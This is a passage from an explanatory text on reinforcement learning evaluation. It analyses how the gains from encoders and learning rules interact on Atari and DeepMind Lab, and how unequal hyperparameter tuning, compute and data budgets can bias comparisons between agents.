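| IMPALA | 93.2% | 191.8% | +98.6 points, or × 2.06 |
| Effect of the agent | +38.3 points, or × 1.70 | +73.9 points, or × 1.63 | |

The deep encoder roughly doubles the median with either agent, and the IMPALA agent raises it by about two-thirds with either encoder. In percentage points, the main effects are 80.8 for the encoder and 56.1 for the agent, which add up to the full gain of 136.9.

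For shares of a multiplicative gain, we put the logarithm of each score into the same formulas:

$$\text{encoder's share} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\ln(117.9/54.9) + \ln(191.8/93.2)\bigr]}{\ln(191.8/54.9)} = \frac{0.743}{1.251} = 59\%$$

The agent accounts for the other 41%. By this calculation, the encoder contributes a factor of 2.10 and the agent a factor of 1.66, which multiply to the 3.49-fold total.

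When calculated from mean scores, the encoder's share of the logarithmic gain falls to 53%. The means are 285.9% for A3C with the shallow encoder, 503.6% for A3C with the deep one, 466.4% for IMPALA with the shallow one and 957.6% for IMPALA with the deep one. The median is still the better guide, but the median of 57 games is the score of the 29th-ranked game, which can be a different game for each combination of encoder and learning rule. A factor of 2.15 in the median therefore need not be the gain on any particular game.

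In the paper's per-game results for IMPALA, the deep encoder improves scores in most games, but the size of the gain varies greatly. It scores higher in 50 games, lower in three (Hero, Krull and Solaris) and the same in four, where both versions score zero. The score rises from 1,002 to 66,782 in Gopher and from 1,726 to 43,596 in Space Invaders. In Pong it rises only from 20.40 to 20.98, because the shallow version is already close to the maximum of 21. The published table has no matching A3C columns, so readers can't use it to calculate the interaction between encoder and learning rule for each game.

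### Why the scale decides whether there is an interaction

The deep encoder raises the median Atari score by 98.6 percentage points for IMPALA and 63.0 for A3C, which is a large interaction of 35.6 points. There is almost no interaction when the effects are measured as ratios, because the deep encoder multiplies IMPALA's score by 2.06 and A3C's by 2.15. The ratio of those two effects is 0.96, where 1 would mean no interaction.

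Both statements describe the same four numbers. If the two changes simply added, the score of the full new system would be 117.9 + 93.2 − 54.9 = 156.2%. If they multiplied, it would be 54.9 × 2.15 × 1.70, or about 200%. The actual score of 191.8% is much nearer to the second prediction. And whenever two improvements multiply, there has to be an interaction in points. If the old system scores $b$, and the changes multiply that by $e$ and $a$, then

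$$I = b\,e\,a - b\,e - b\,a + b = b\,(e-1)(a-1),$$

which is positive whenever both changes help. Take an agent that scores 50%, and two changes that each double its score. Either change alone adds 50 points and both together add 150, which leaves an interaction of 50 points. Nothing about the two changes fits together especially well. A doubling just adds more points to a higher score.

The choice of scale also determines how much the order of the upgrades matters. The table shows the encoder's share of the total gain under each convention.

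| Score and scale | Encoder upgraded first | Encoder upgraded second | Average | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, points | 46% | 72% | 59% | 35.6 points |
| Median, ratios | 61% | 58% | 59% | × 0.96 |
| Mean, points | 32% | 73% | 53% | 273.5 points |
| Mean, ratios | 47% | 60% | 53% | × 1.17 |

A writer could report 32% from this table to play down the encoder, or 73% to promote it. The averages vary less, staying between 53% and 59%, which is a good reason to use them.

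Espeholt and colleagues write that IMPALA can make "better use of deeper neural networks" than A3C-based agents. This is a claim about an interaction, so whether it holds depends on the scale. It holds for the means in both points and ratios, but for the medians only in points. I think the Atari evidence for it is weak, because the table has one number per cell and no error ranges. Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects because the errors of all four cells add up. If each cell's score were uncertain by 5%, the encoder's average factor would also be uncertain by about 5%, but the ratio interaction would be uncertain by about 10%, so an estimate of 0.96 would be indistinguishable from 1.

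Neither ratios nor point differences suit every purpose. Ratios need a meaningful zero. The human-normalised score has one, the level of random play, but ratios make no sense when an agent plays worse than random and its score is negative. Point differences are easier to read but exaggerate the effect of whichever improvement is added last. Near a ceiling, as in Pong, both scales make the second improvement look useless because the score has no room left to rise. The simplest safeguard is to report all four scores so that readers can use whichever scale they prefer.

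Some interactions survive any change of scale, namely those in which a change helps in one setting and hurts in another. Andres and colleagues found one when they swapped networks while keeping PPO as the learning rule. They replaced the convolutional networks with small dense ones and counted the frames each agent needed to play one of the easier MiniGrid tasks optimally. With RIDE's bonus, the dense networks cut this from 2.49 million to 1.42 million frames. With a bonus based on counting visits to each state, they raised it from 0.93 million to 1.64 million. With a third kind of bonus, the agent no longer solved the task within 20 million frames. The two designs are nearly the same size, with 29,896 parameters in the convolutional actor and critic and 27,784 in the dense ones. No rescaling can turn a speed-up and a slow-down into the same effect, so here the question "which network is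 better?" has no answer until someone names the bonus. (With three runs per setting, the exact figures are rough.)

### DeepMind Lab, where the agent mattered more

Espeholt and colleagues ran a similar comparison on DMLab-30, this time training a single agent on all thirty 3D tasks at once. A3C with the deep encoder scored 23.8%, IMPALA with the shallow encoder 37.1%, and IMPALA with the deep encoder 46.5%. Switching from A3C to IMPALA with the deep encoder therefore multiplies the score by 1.95, while switching from the shallow to the deep encoder within IMPALA multiplies it by only 1.25.

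The paper's conclusion uses a higher figure for IMPALA, 49.4%, but that agent also had population-based training, which adjusts settings such as the learning rate during training. A3C didn't have it, so 46.5% is the score to compare with A3C's.

The fourth cell, A3C with the shallow encoder, is missing. Without it we can't calculate the interaction or the exact shares. We can still tell which main effect is larger, because subtracting one from the other makes the missing score cancel out:

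$$E - A = y_{10} - y_{01}$$

The encoder has the larger main effect if the old agent with the new encoder beats the new agent with the old encoder, and otherwise the agent does. On DMLab-30 the first pairing scores 23.8% and the second 37.1%, so the agent has the larger effect whatever the missing score is. On Atari they score 117.9% and 93.2%, so the encoder does. The ranking is the same in points and in ratios, since both scales keep the two scores in the same order. These pairings are therefore the two to add when a researcher has already run the old and new systems and can do only two more runs. With only one more, the researcher will have to guess at the sizes of the effects.

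On DMLab-30, the encoder's share of the logarithmic gain depends on the guess about the missing A3C score. If the encoder improved A3C by the same factor of 1.25 as in IMPALA, the missing score would be about 19% and the encoder's share would be 25%. The share would be 17% if the encoder did nothing for A3C, and 31% if it added the same 9.4 points as in IMPALA.

Why do the two benchmarks disagree? Several things changed between them:

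- The Atari agents each learned one game, while the DMLab-30 agents learned thirty tasks together. For IMPALA with the deep encoder this made little difference on DMLab-30, where separate agents for each task scored 44.5%. There is no such figure for A3C.
- On DMLab-30 both networks had an LSTM, and the shallow one had two convolutional layers instead of three. It had 1.2 million parameters, compared with 1.6 million in the deep one.
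- Each DMLab-30 score is the best from a search over 24 settings, drawn from the same ranges for every agent. On Atari all four combinations used one fixed group of settings, which came from tuning A3C with the shallow network.

The cap of 100% per task is a less likely explanation, because even the best IMPALA agent passed the human score on only three of the thirty tasks. The other explanations are hard to separate, because the benchmarks differ in all these ways at once. Comparing an old agent with a new one has the same problem, and solving it here would require another crossed experiment.

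The size of the agent's effect also depends on whether we measure it in time or in frames. With the deep encoder in both, IMPALA took around 10 hours on DMLab-30 to reach the score that A3C approached after 7.5 days. That is a speedup of about 18 times, but most of it comes from processing frames faster, not from learning more from each one.

### What the change of agent includes

The comparison separates the encoder from the rest of the agent, which includes more than the learning rule. In A3C, each worker plays the game, calculates its own weight changes and sends them to a central server. In IMPALA, the workers send stretches of play instead, and the learner updates the weights from batches of them, using V-trace to correct for the delay between play and update. The factor of 1.66 on Atari covers all of these differences, so only part of it comes from the learning rule and is "algorithmic"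 in the narrow sense.

Using more machines for learning probably didn't contribute much to IMPALA's score. On DMLab-30, going from one learner to eight made IMPALA seven times as fast, but its score stayed nearly the same (49.4% with one learner and 49.1% with eight).

A good part of the improvement from A3C to IMPALA may come from learning from batches. Espeholt and colleagues also tested batched A2C, a relative of A3C that runs many copies of the environment in step and learns from them together. It has no delay to correct, so it doesn't need V-trace. They trained batched A2C, A3C and IMPALA on five separate DeepMind Lab tasks with the shallow encoder. In every task, the best final score came from either batched A2C or IMPALA, and IMPALA beat batched A2C in only two of the five. Nobody ran batched A2C in the Atari comparison, though, so it is a guess that batching explains part of the gain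 there too.

V-trace itself has a proper ablation. It sets the critic's target for the state $s_t$ to

$$v_t = V(s_t) + \sum_{k=t}^{t+n-1} \gamma^{k-t} \Bigl(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1} c_i\Bigr)\, \rho_k \bigl(r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\bigr).$$

The bracket at the end is the surprise at step $k$, the difference between what happened and what the critic predicted. The weights $\rho$ and $c$ are the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that played it, capped at 1 in these experiments. The weight $\rho_k$ reduces the influence of actions that the current policy would rarely take. The product of the $c_i$ reduces the influence of later surprises when the two policies differ on the steps leading up to them. V-trace corrects for a delay that IMPALA's own design creates. Without that delay, the two policies are identical, every weight is 1, and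 the formula becomes the ordinary target that adds up $n$ rewards.

Espeholt and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on the same five tasks:

- *One-step correction* weights the actor's updates but leaves the critic's target uncorrected.
- *Small constant* only adds a tiny number to prevent numerical errors when an action's probability is close to zero.
- *None* has no correction.

Each version ran twice, once with only fresh experience and once with half of every batch drawn from a replay memory. Replay makes the experience older and increases the mismatch between policies. Each entry shows the final return without replay and then with it, averaged over the three best settings.

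| Correction | Water maze | Keys and doors | Laser tag | Goal finding | Fruit collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-trace | 46.8 → 47.1 | 32.9 → 35.8 | 31.3 → 34.5 | 229.2 → 250.8 | 43.8 → 46.9 |
| One-step | 51.8 → 54.7 | 35.9 → 34.4 | 25.4 → 26.4 | 215.8 → 204.8 | 43.7 → 41.6 |
| Small constant | 44.2 → 30.4 | 27.3 → 30.2 | 4.3 → 3.9 | 107.7 → 101.5 | 41.5 → 37.6 |
| None | 40.3 → 35.0 | 29.1 → 21.1 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 94.9 → 85.0 | 16.1 → 11.2 |

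Some correction is clearly necessary. Without replay, V-trace scores about 2.2 times as high as no correction by geometric mean, and more than six times as high in laser tag. But the simpler one-step correction achieves nearly all of this gain. Without replay, V-trace scores only about 2% higher than one-step correction on average, and lower on two tasks. With replay, its average advantage grows to about 10%.

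This ablation is also a factorial comparison, because it crosses the correction with replay. Replay raises the score on all five tasks with V-trace and lowers it on all five without a correction. Because the effect changes sign, no choice of scale can remove the interaction. A researcher who tested replay only in the uncorrected agent would have concluded that it lowers scores.

The ablation doesn't vary the encoder, so it can't show whether V-trace helps more or less with a deeper one. Testing this would require varying the encoder, batching and V-trace independently, which gives $2^3 = 8$ cells, or 456 training runs with one run per game on 57 games. The number doubles with each new factor. Crossing all six of Rainbow's changes to DQN would take 64 cells and 3,648 runs, even with only one seed each. This is why most papers test one component at a time, and why a two-by-two comparison of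 the two most important changes is often the largest practical experiment.

### A newer crossing of agents and encoders

In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained agents with every combination of two training methods (IMPALA and PPO) and two encoders (the Nature CNN and the IMPALA encoder). They used a language model to write JavaScript versions of 8 Atari and 16 Procgen games. They trained each combination on each game for 100 million steps with three seeds, for a total of 288 runs. But they aimed to show how fast the games run, and they give final scores only for the IMPALA encoder and learning curves for the Nature CNN. We therefore can't calculate the encoder's main effect or its interaction with the training method from the published numbers.

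With the IMPALA encoder in place, the effect of the training method depends heavily on the game. In CoinRun, IMPALA training scores 108.1 and PPO 11.8, while in BigFish IMPALA scores 18.5 and PPO 31.4. Truong and colleagues count PPO as the winner in 17 of the 24 games, but in their table of final scores it is ahead in 13. Several games are close to a tie, so the count depends on how you treat small differences.

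As with A3C and IMPALA, the training methods differ in more than the learning rule. The IMPALA agent clips every reward to between −1 and 1 and uses a discount factor of 0.99. The PPO agent learns from unclipped rewards, uses a discount factor of 0.999, and goes over each batch of experience three times instead of once. These settings could easily account for some of the large differences between games.

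For training speed, the paper does give all four cells, in steps per second averaged over the 24 games:

| | Nature CNN | IMPALA encoder | Effect of the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA agent | 1,070,000 | 350,000 | 3.1 times slower |
| PPO agent | 185,000 | 68,000 | 2.7 times slower |
| Effect of the agent | 5.8 times faster | 5.1 times faster | |

The deeper encoder slows both agents by close to a factor of three, a drop of 720,000 steps per second for the IMPALA agent and 117,000 for the PPO agent. The difference in speed between the agents comes mostly from hardware and engineering, since the IMPALA agent ran on four graphics processors at reduced numerical precision and the PPO agent ran on one at full precision. The encoder's effect is more informative because it is similar in two very different set-ups. A threefold slowdown is a substantial drawback to weigh against any gain in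 score per frame.

In one game, Freeway, the encoder made no difference to IMPALA's score. The agent has to get a chicken across a busy road, and IMPALA scored zero with both encoders and all three seeds, while PPO reached 12 to 13 points in five of its six runs. Espeholt and colleagues also recorded zero on the original Freeway with both of their encoders. V-trace is probably not the cause, because their single IMPALA agent for all 57 games also used V-trace and the deep encoder, and it scored 21.4. That agent had also learned from 56 other games, with settings that changed during training, so the zeros more likely come from how the single-game agents explored or were set up.

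## Giving both sides equal tuning, parameters and compute

The Atari and DMLab-30 comparisons of A3C and IMPALA both kept "everything else equal", but they measure different things. On Atari, all the combinations used the same settings, so the scores show what the deep encoder adds when a researcher puts it into an agent and changes nothing else. On DMLab-30, each combination had its own search for settings, so the scores show how well each one does after some tuning.

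*Hyperparameters* are the values that a researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the discount factor. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, count 16 of them in DQN and 25 in Rainbow, leaving out those that describe the network. When two agents have different networks, a researcher can hold at least five things equal:

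| Held equal | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters | Does the new network help in the existing agent as it stands? | The values may suit only the old network |
| Tuning effort | Which network is better for someone who can afford this much search? | One network may depend on the search more than the other |
| Parameters | Is the design better at a given size? | The arithmetic per frame can differ several-fold |
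| Training time | Which network gives the better agent after a day on this machine? | The answer depends on the hardware and the code |
| Frames | Which network learns more from the same experience? | One network may cost far more per frame |

These conditions conflict. If one encoder takes three times as long per frame as the other, the two agents can train on equal numbers of frames or for equal time, but not both. Anyone who claims that one encoder is better therefore has to state which condition the comparison met.

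### Shared hyperparameters favour the network they were tuned for

Henderson, Islam and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They trained agents to move simulated bodies, using small dense networks with no image encoder. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper, a one-legged body that has to hop forward, with its default policy network of two 64-unit layers. It scored 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units and every other setting at its default. The same enlargement raised the score of DDPG, another actor-critic method, from 4,198 to 5,579 on the running body HalfCheetah.

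Henderson and colleagues also measured how far each update moved the policy, and it moved about 34 times as far with the large network. They suggest that the large network may need a different learning rate or a different limit on policy changes. Because the score of 61 came from enlarging the network without changing the step size, it doesn't show how well PPO could do with a large network.

Furuta, Kozuno and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Adaptation of Algorithmic and Implementational Innovations in Inference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, swapped network sizes between three actor-critic methods called MPO, AWR and SAC. Each method's usual code comes with its own network: large for MPO, medium for SAC and small for AWR. They trained every method with every size, ten seeds each, on six simulated bodies. These are the final scores on the two bodies with the most complex observations:

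| Method and its usual size | Ant: small | Ant: medium | Ant: large | Humanoid: small | Humanoid: medium | Humanoid: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO (large) | 3,587 | 5,192 | 6,584 | 4,745 | 6,015 | 5,709 |
| SAC (medium) | 3,290 | 5,532 | 7,495 | 7,724 | 8,081 | 8,255 |
| AWR (small) | 1,127 | 413 | 35 | 5,573 | 3,849 | 665 |

MPO beats SAC on Ant by 6,584 to 5,532 when each method has its usual network, but SAC wins by 7,495 to 6,584 when both have the large one. Giving every method the large network also disadvantages AWR, which then barely learns on Ant. Swapping the networks changed only the number and size of the layers, so each method kept its own optimiser and learning rates. AWR's learning rate for its value network is 100 times MPO's. Retuning might therefore improve some of the bad pairings of method and network, as it might have improved PPO's result on Hopper.

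Other components transferred more easily between methods. Adding layer normalisation to SAC raised its Ant score from 5,532 to 7,349, and removing it from MPO cut the score from 6,584 to 2,135. By contrast, SAC depends on a function that squashes its actions into the allowed range. Removing this function cut SAC's Hopper score from 3,013 to 6, while adding it to MPO lowered the HalfCheetah score from 11,769 to 9,523. Furuta and colleagues call such components "co-adapted" to their method.

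Even a hyperparameter value that nearly everyone uses can bias a comparison. Atari agents have long used DQN's batch size of 32. *Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro, 2023) also tested 8, 16 and 64. With a batch of 8, QR-DQN (a distributional agent that predicts quantiles of the return) scored 50% higher and trained 29% faster than with 32. No learning rate tested with a batch of 32 closed the gap. Rainbow and IQN, a successor of QR-DQN, also did better with small batches. Plain DQN did better with them only when it used multi-step targets.

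They then gave QR-DQN two bigger encoders, the Nature CNN at four times its width and the IMPALA encoder. Both benefited more from their extra width or depth with a batch size of 8 than with 32. Comparing the encoders at the inherited batch size of 32 would therefore have understated what the bigger ones add.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025), by contrast, reports that larger batches quickly make value estimates less accurate in a small network but not in a large one. The two studies differ on which batch size suits a large network, but in both, using the same batch size for both networks favours one of them.

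Inherited hyperparameters will usually favour the older network, so a gain that appears without retuning is fairly convincing. Kooi and colleagues found such a gain with Hadamax. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) follows a common compromise in which both sides keep the baseline's tuned hyperparameters and network, and the search covers only the two hyperparameters that the new component adds. The new side still gets some tuning that the baseline doesn't.

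### How unequal search produces a gain

Call one complete choice of hyperparameters a *setting*. Suppose that an old and a new encoder are equally good, and that scores across settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points around the same average. A researcher who tries $n$ settings and reports the best can expect a score of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma\, m_n,$$

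where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points above average | 0 | 11.6 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 25.1 |

If the new encoder is tuned over 20 settings and the old one over 5, the new one will appear 7 points better even though the two are identical. If the old encoder gets a single untuned setting, the apparent gain is almost 19 points.

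Researchers can try more hyperparameter settings than their papers report. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) counts the network's depth, width and activation function as hyperparameters. A researcher who designs ten encoders, trains each with two learning rates and publishes the best result has tried 20 settings, even if the paper reports only the two learning rates.

Noise between training runs adds to the problem. Suppose true quality varies across settings with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck varies across runs by the same amount. If 20 settings are run once each, the best will score about 26 points above average, but new runs of that setting would average only about 13 points above, because half of its lead was luck. The remedy is to rerun the winner with new seeds and report only those runs. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* does this with 20 additional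 seeds.

Tuning each game separately makes the effect even larger. In the example, picking the best of 20 settings for each game adds 18.7 points in every game. If the researcher must use one setting for all 57 Atari games, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Assuming that a setting's effects are independent across games, its average over 57 games has a standard deviation of $10/\sqrt{57} = 1.3$ points, and the best of 20 is about 2.5 points above average. Real settings have some effects in common across games, so the true gain lies between 2.5 and 18.7 points. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends a single setting for all environments. Over many repeated selections in its experiments, the learning rates picked by per-environment tuning varied more widely than those picked by the single-setting method.

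Some papers now report the score as a function of the search budget. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does so for a maze task, using a grid of 60 settings and a simulated search that gradually concentrates on the promising ones. The new method's expected success rate is 65% after one evaluation, 80% after 35 and 84% after 200. The best competing method, tuned for each task, reaches 53%. Unequal search can't explain this lead, because the new method is already ahead after one evaluation. But going from one evaluation to 200 adds 19 points, which is more than the total improvement many papers report.

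### Gains that depend on tuning

Even when both encoders get the same tuning budget, the one whose scores vary more across hyperparameter settings can end up with a higher best score. Suppose the new encoder has the same average score as the old one, but a standard deviation of 15 points across settings instead of 10. After 20 settings each, its best score will be about 9 points higher. This advantage only helps people who can run that search, because with a single setting the two encoders have the same expected score.

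Adkins and colleagues measure this dependence directly. Let $S_e(h)$ be the score of setting $h$ in environment $e$, rescaled so that environments are comparable, and let $N$ be the number of environments. The *sensitivity* of a method is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e} \max_h S_e(h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e} S_e(h).$$

The left-hand term is the average score when each environment uses its own best setting, and the right-hand term is the average score of the best single setting. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.3 in another, and a second setting scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning per environment gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. The best single setting is the second, which averages 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20.

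They applied the measure to PPO and six variants that normalise its observations, its targets or its advantages. With 625 settings, five simulated bodies and 200 runs of each combination, the experiment took more than 4.3 million training runs. No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both, and in two of them sensitivity rose by more than the score. Since the best single-setting score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, these two variants are worse than plain PPO for anyone who uses one setting everywhere. Whether PPO or one of these variants ranked higher also depended on how many hyperparameters were tuned.

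These were changes to the learning rule and its inputs, but researchers could measure an encoder the same way, using the runs from their ordinary hyperparameter search.

The hyperparameters to search depend on the benchmark. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the learning rate was the most influential hyperparameter for every algorithm across 54 Atari environments. In 57 continuous-control environments, the most influential hyperparameter varied, and a search over the learning rate and a few other standard hyperparameters could miss it. Searching only over learning rates, as the Impoola paper did, is therefore easier to defend for games than for robot control.

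### Equal parameters are not equal compute

Matching parameter counts guards against the objection that a new network wins only because it is bigger. Wang and colleagues did this when they enlarged the single-stream network to match their dueling network. For encoders, though, the parameter count is a poor guide to cost. For a stack of four 84 × 84 frames, the layers described earlier give these totals:

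| Encoder with its dense layer | Parameters | Multiplications per input |
|---|---|---|
| Nature CNN, 512 units | 1.68 million | 9.3 million |
| IMPALA encoder, 256 units | 1.09 million | 54 million |

The IMPALA encoder has about a third fewer parameters but needs nearly six times the arithmetic, because a convolution uses each weight at every position in the image, while a dense layer uses each weight once. In the IMPALA encoder's first block, each weight in a residual unit is used in 42 × 42 = 1,764 multiplications per input. Widening the dense layer can also match the totals, but it leaves the convolutions, which are the part under study, as unequal as before.

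Training time is closer to what people pay for. If the new encoder takes three times as long per frame, an agent with the old encoder could use the same time to play three times as many frames or to update its weights more often. A comparison at equal time should give the old encoder whichever option helps it more. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* studies how to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger network and more updates per step of experience.

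However, time depends on the machine, and in some agents the learning does too. In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained two sets of IMPALA agents with identical hyperparameters, but made the learner in one set pause for a second after every update. The policy changed 12 or 13 times during each 240-step stretch of play without the pause, and about once with it. The learning curves, averaged over ten seeds, were visibly different. A slower encoder also slows the learner, so in an agent like IMPALA a new encoder may change how out of date the experience is, even if all other settings stay the same.

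Huang and colleagues' main experiments show one way to deal with this. They gave every agent the IMPALA encoder, the same type of cloud machine and 200 million frames, and reported training time beside the score. On one graphics processor, two IMPALA implementations both reached a median score of about 165%, but one trained 6.8 times faster.

Both sides also need the same code base. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five public implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three reached superhuman scores in half of their runs, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. When the researchers repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, two of the three conclusions they tested reversed. A baseline score copied from a paper that used different code is therefore weak evidence,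 even if the hyperparameters match.

### A ranking at one data budget may not hold at another

Atari comparisons usually give every agent the same number of frames, but that number can vary. The Atari 100K benchmark allows 100,000 agent steps, or 400,000 frames, which is one five-hundredth of the standard 200 million. SimPLe, an agent built for small amounts of data, beat Rainbow on this benchmark because Rainbow had been tuned for 500 times as much data. Another team then retuned Rainbow for the small budget, with an update at every step instead of every fourth and targets that add up ten rewards instead of three. The retuned agent, called DER (data-efficient Rainbow), beat SimPLe.

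Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe this case and then test how general the problem is. They varied 12 hyperparameters in DER and a second agent over 26 games, in about 108,000 runs. The best values for one agent mostly suited the other, but the best values at 100,000 steps were mostly not the best at 40 million frames, and they varied even more from game to game. The variation between games casts doubt on the common practice of tuning on three to five games and then reporting results on all of them.

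Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, went back to older agents that papers on Atari 100K had left out. One was the dueling agent from 2016. The distributional agents C51, QR-DQN and IQN came later and belong to the family that led at 200 million frames, so researchers had assumed that this family was also the one to beat at 100,000 steps. The human-normalised scores at 100,000 steps were:

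| Agent | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 23.0% | 29.2% | 7.6% |
| Double DQN | 9.2% | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| C51 | 9.4% | 31.1% | 2.7% |
| QR-DQN | 8.2% | 21.7% | 1.9% |
| IQN | 5.3% | 20.5% | 0.9% |

The dueling agent has more than twice the median score of any other agent here. It doesn't have the highest mean, so its advantage comes from doing passably on more games.

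The choice of baseline also changed the size of a published gain. DrQ is a dueling agent that trains on randomly shifted images, and its designers reported an 82% improvement over DER. Korkmaz puts its improvement over the dueling agent it modifies at 11%. A later reimplementation of DrQ scored below that dueling agent.

This evidence has a serious weakness. Korkmaz ran all the baselines with DrQ's hyperparameters to keep the comparison fair, but DrQ builds on dueling, so those values probably suit the dueling agent better than they suit C51 or IQN. The same problem arose with PPO on Hopper and AWR on Ant. Tuning each agent separately might shrink or remove the dueling agent's lead.

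The theoretical argument for a change in ranking is stronger. It uses a known bound for agents that estimate values as a weighted sum of $d$ features. Over $K$ episodes, the total return such an agent loses by not playing perfectly grows roughly as

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\mathcal{I}K,$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ measures how badly the features fit the task. The $d\sqrt{K}$ term is the cost of learning the weights, which is higher for a bigger model. The other term is the cost of a poor fit, which never stops growing. Take a small model with $d = 25$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.02$, and a large one with $d = 100$ and $\mathcal{I} = 0.001$. After 10,000 episodes, the small model has lost 3,500 and the large one 10,100. After 10 million episodes, the small one has lost about 1.08 million and the large one about 0.42 million. The lines cross near 700,000 episodes.

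The bound ignores constant factors and doesn't cover deep networks, which learn their own features, so it doesn't imply that small encoders always perform better when data is scarce. BBF, for example, does well on Atari 100K with its widened encoder. The bound does show that a reversal can occur without a mistake in either experiment. Similarly, cutting the batch size made little difference to three agents at 100,000 steps but a much larger one at 30 million frames.

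### What to disclose

*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 textbook, recommends tuning the baseline with at least as much care and compute as the new method, and stating the tuning budget. Two recent papers report their tuning briefly. *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient* (2026) includes a table of the values searched, the number of settings tried and the setting chosen for each method and environment. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) gives every method 30 search trials with 20 seeds each, then trains the winning setting with up to 100 fresh seeds. Its new method has two more hyperparameters than the baseline, so the same 30 trials cover a larger space, which if anything favours the baseline.

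A report that credits a gain to an encoder should disclose:

- every hyperparameter on both sides, and whether its value was inherited, searched or set by hand
- the network and data budget for which any inherited values were originally tuned
- the ranges searched, the number of settings tried on each side, and the seeds and frames spent on each setting
- the number of encoder designs tried before the final one
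- whether each game had its own setting, and which games the researchers used for tuning
- whether the final scores come from fresh seeds
- both sides' scores under the shared default setting as well as after tuning
- parameters and arithmetic per frame, with the encoder and the head listed separately
- training time, hardware, numerical precision and code base
- the score of the exact agent that the new one modifies, run in the same code
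- full learning curves, with the units given as frames or agent steps, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes with the amount of data

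## Measuring gains from input processing and implementation details

When Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN, they compared it with a linear agent, which has no neural network and adds up weighted features of the screen. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the linear agent scored −19 and DQN scored 20. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, later got a linear agent to 20.1, mainly by giving it better features, so closing the gap in Pong did not require deep learning.

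Researchers have asked how much of DQN's success came from assumptions about images that its designers built into the network. The same question applies to screen preprocessing, emulator settings and small choices in an agent's code. Any of these can produce a gain that seems to come from the encoder or the learning rule, even if the agents being compared had equal tuning and compute.

### Rebuilding DQN's view of the screen by hand

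A linear agent estimates the value of an action as

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_{a,i}\,\phi_i(s),$$

where each feature $\phi_i$ is 1 if some fact about the screen is true and 0 if it is false. Programmers fix the features in advance and the agent learns only the weights $\theta$, so the features do the job of an encoder that never learns.

Liang and colleagues trained the weights with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning. Its target uses the action the agent takes next, whereas Q-learning's uses the action with the highest estimated value. Sarsa(λ) also passes part of each error back to features that were active a little earlier. With their settings, a feature that was active ten decisions ago gets about 32% of the correction a current one gets. They kept this learning rule throughout and improved the features in three steps.

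They started from an older feature set called *Basic*, which divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and records which of the Atari's 128 colours appear in each tile. An agent with these features can learn that a white pixel in a certain tile is good, but it has to learn this separately for each tile.

The first step, B-PROS, adds relative positions. A feature might be "there is a yellow pixel three tiles below a red pixel", which is true wherever the pair appears on the screen. Such a feature discards absolute position, as pooling does to a lesser degree inside a convolutional encoder. B-PROST then adds time by pairing colours on the current screen with colours from five frames earlier, so the agent can tell which way a ball is moving. The last step, Blob-PROST, replaces single pixels with *blobs*, connected regions of one colour, because Atari games often draw objects that way.

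| Features | Number of features | Pong, 5,000 games | Pong, 200M frames | Q\*bert, 200M frames | Asterix, 200M frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28,672 | −19.2 | | | |
| B-PROS | 6.9 million | 4.9 | 10.9 | 3,648 | 8,194 |
| B-PROST | 20.6 million | | 18.9 | 3,609 | 8,929 |
| Blob-PROST | 114.7 million | | 20.1 | 6,947 | 4,401 |
| DQN | | | 18.9 | 10,596 | 6,012 |

The linear scores are averages over 24 independent trials. The two Pong columns come from different test conditions, so only differences within a column measure the effect of the features.

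An earlier feature set called BASS serves as a control for the jump from −19.2 to 4.9 in Pong. BASS also paired up colours, but it tied each pair to fixed places on the screen, and it scored −19.0. Pairing alone therefore gained only 0.2 points, and nearly all of the improvement came from ignoring where on the screen the pair was.

Unequal tuning may have helped B-PROS a little. Liang and colleagues chose their settings on nine games that included Pong, which the designers of the older features hadn't tuned on. But B-PROS beat all four older feature sets in 41 of 53 games, including 32 of the 44 outside those nine.

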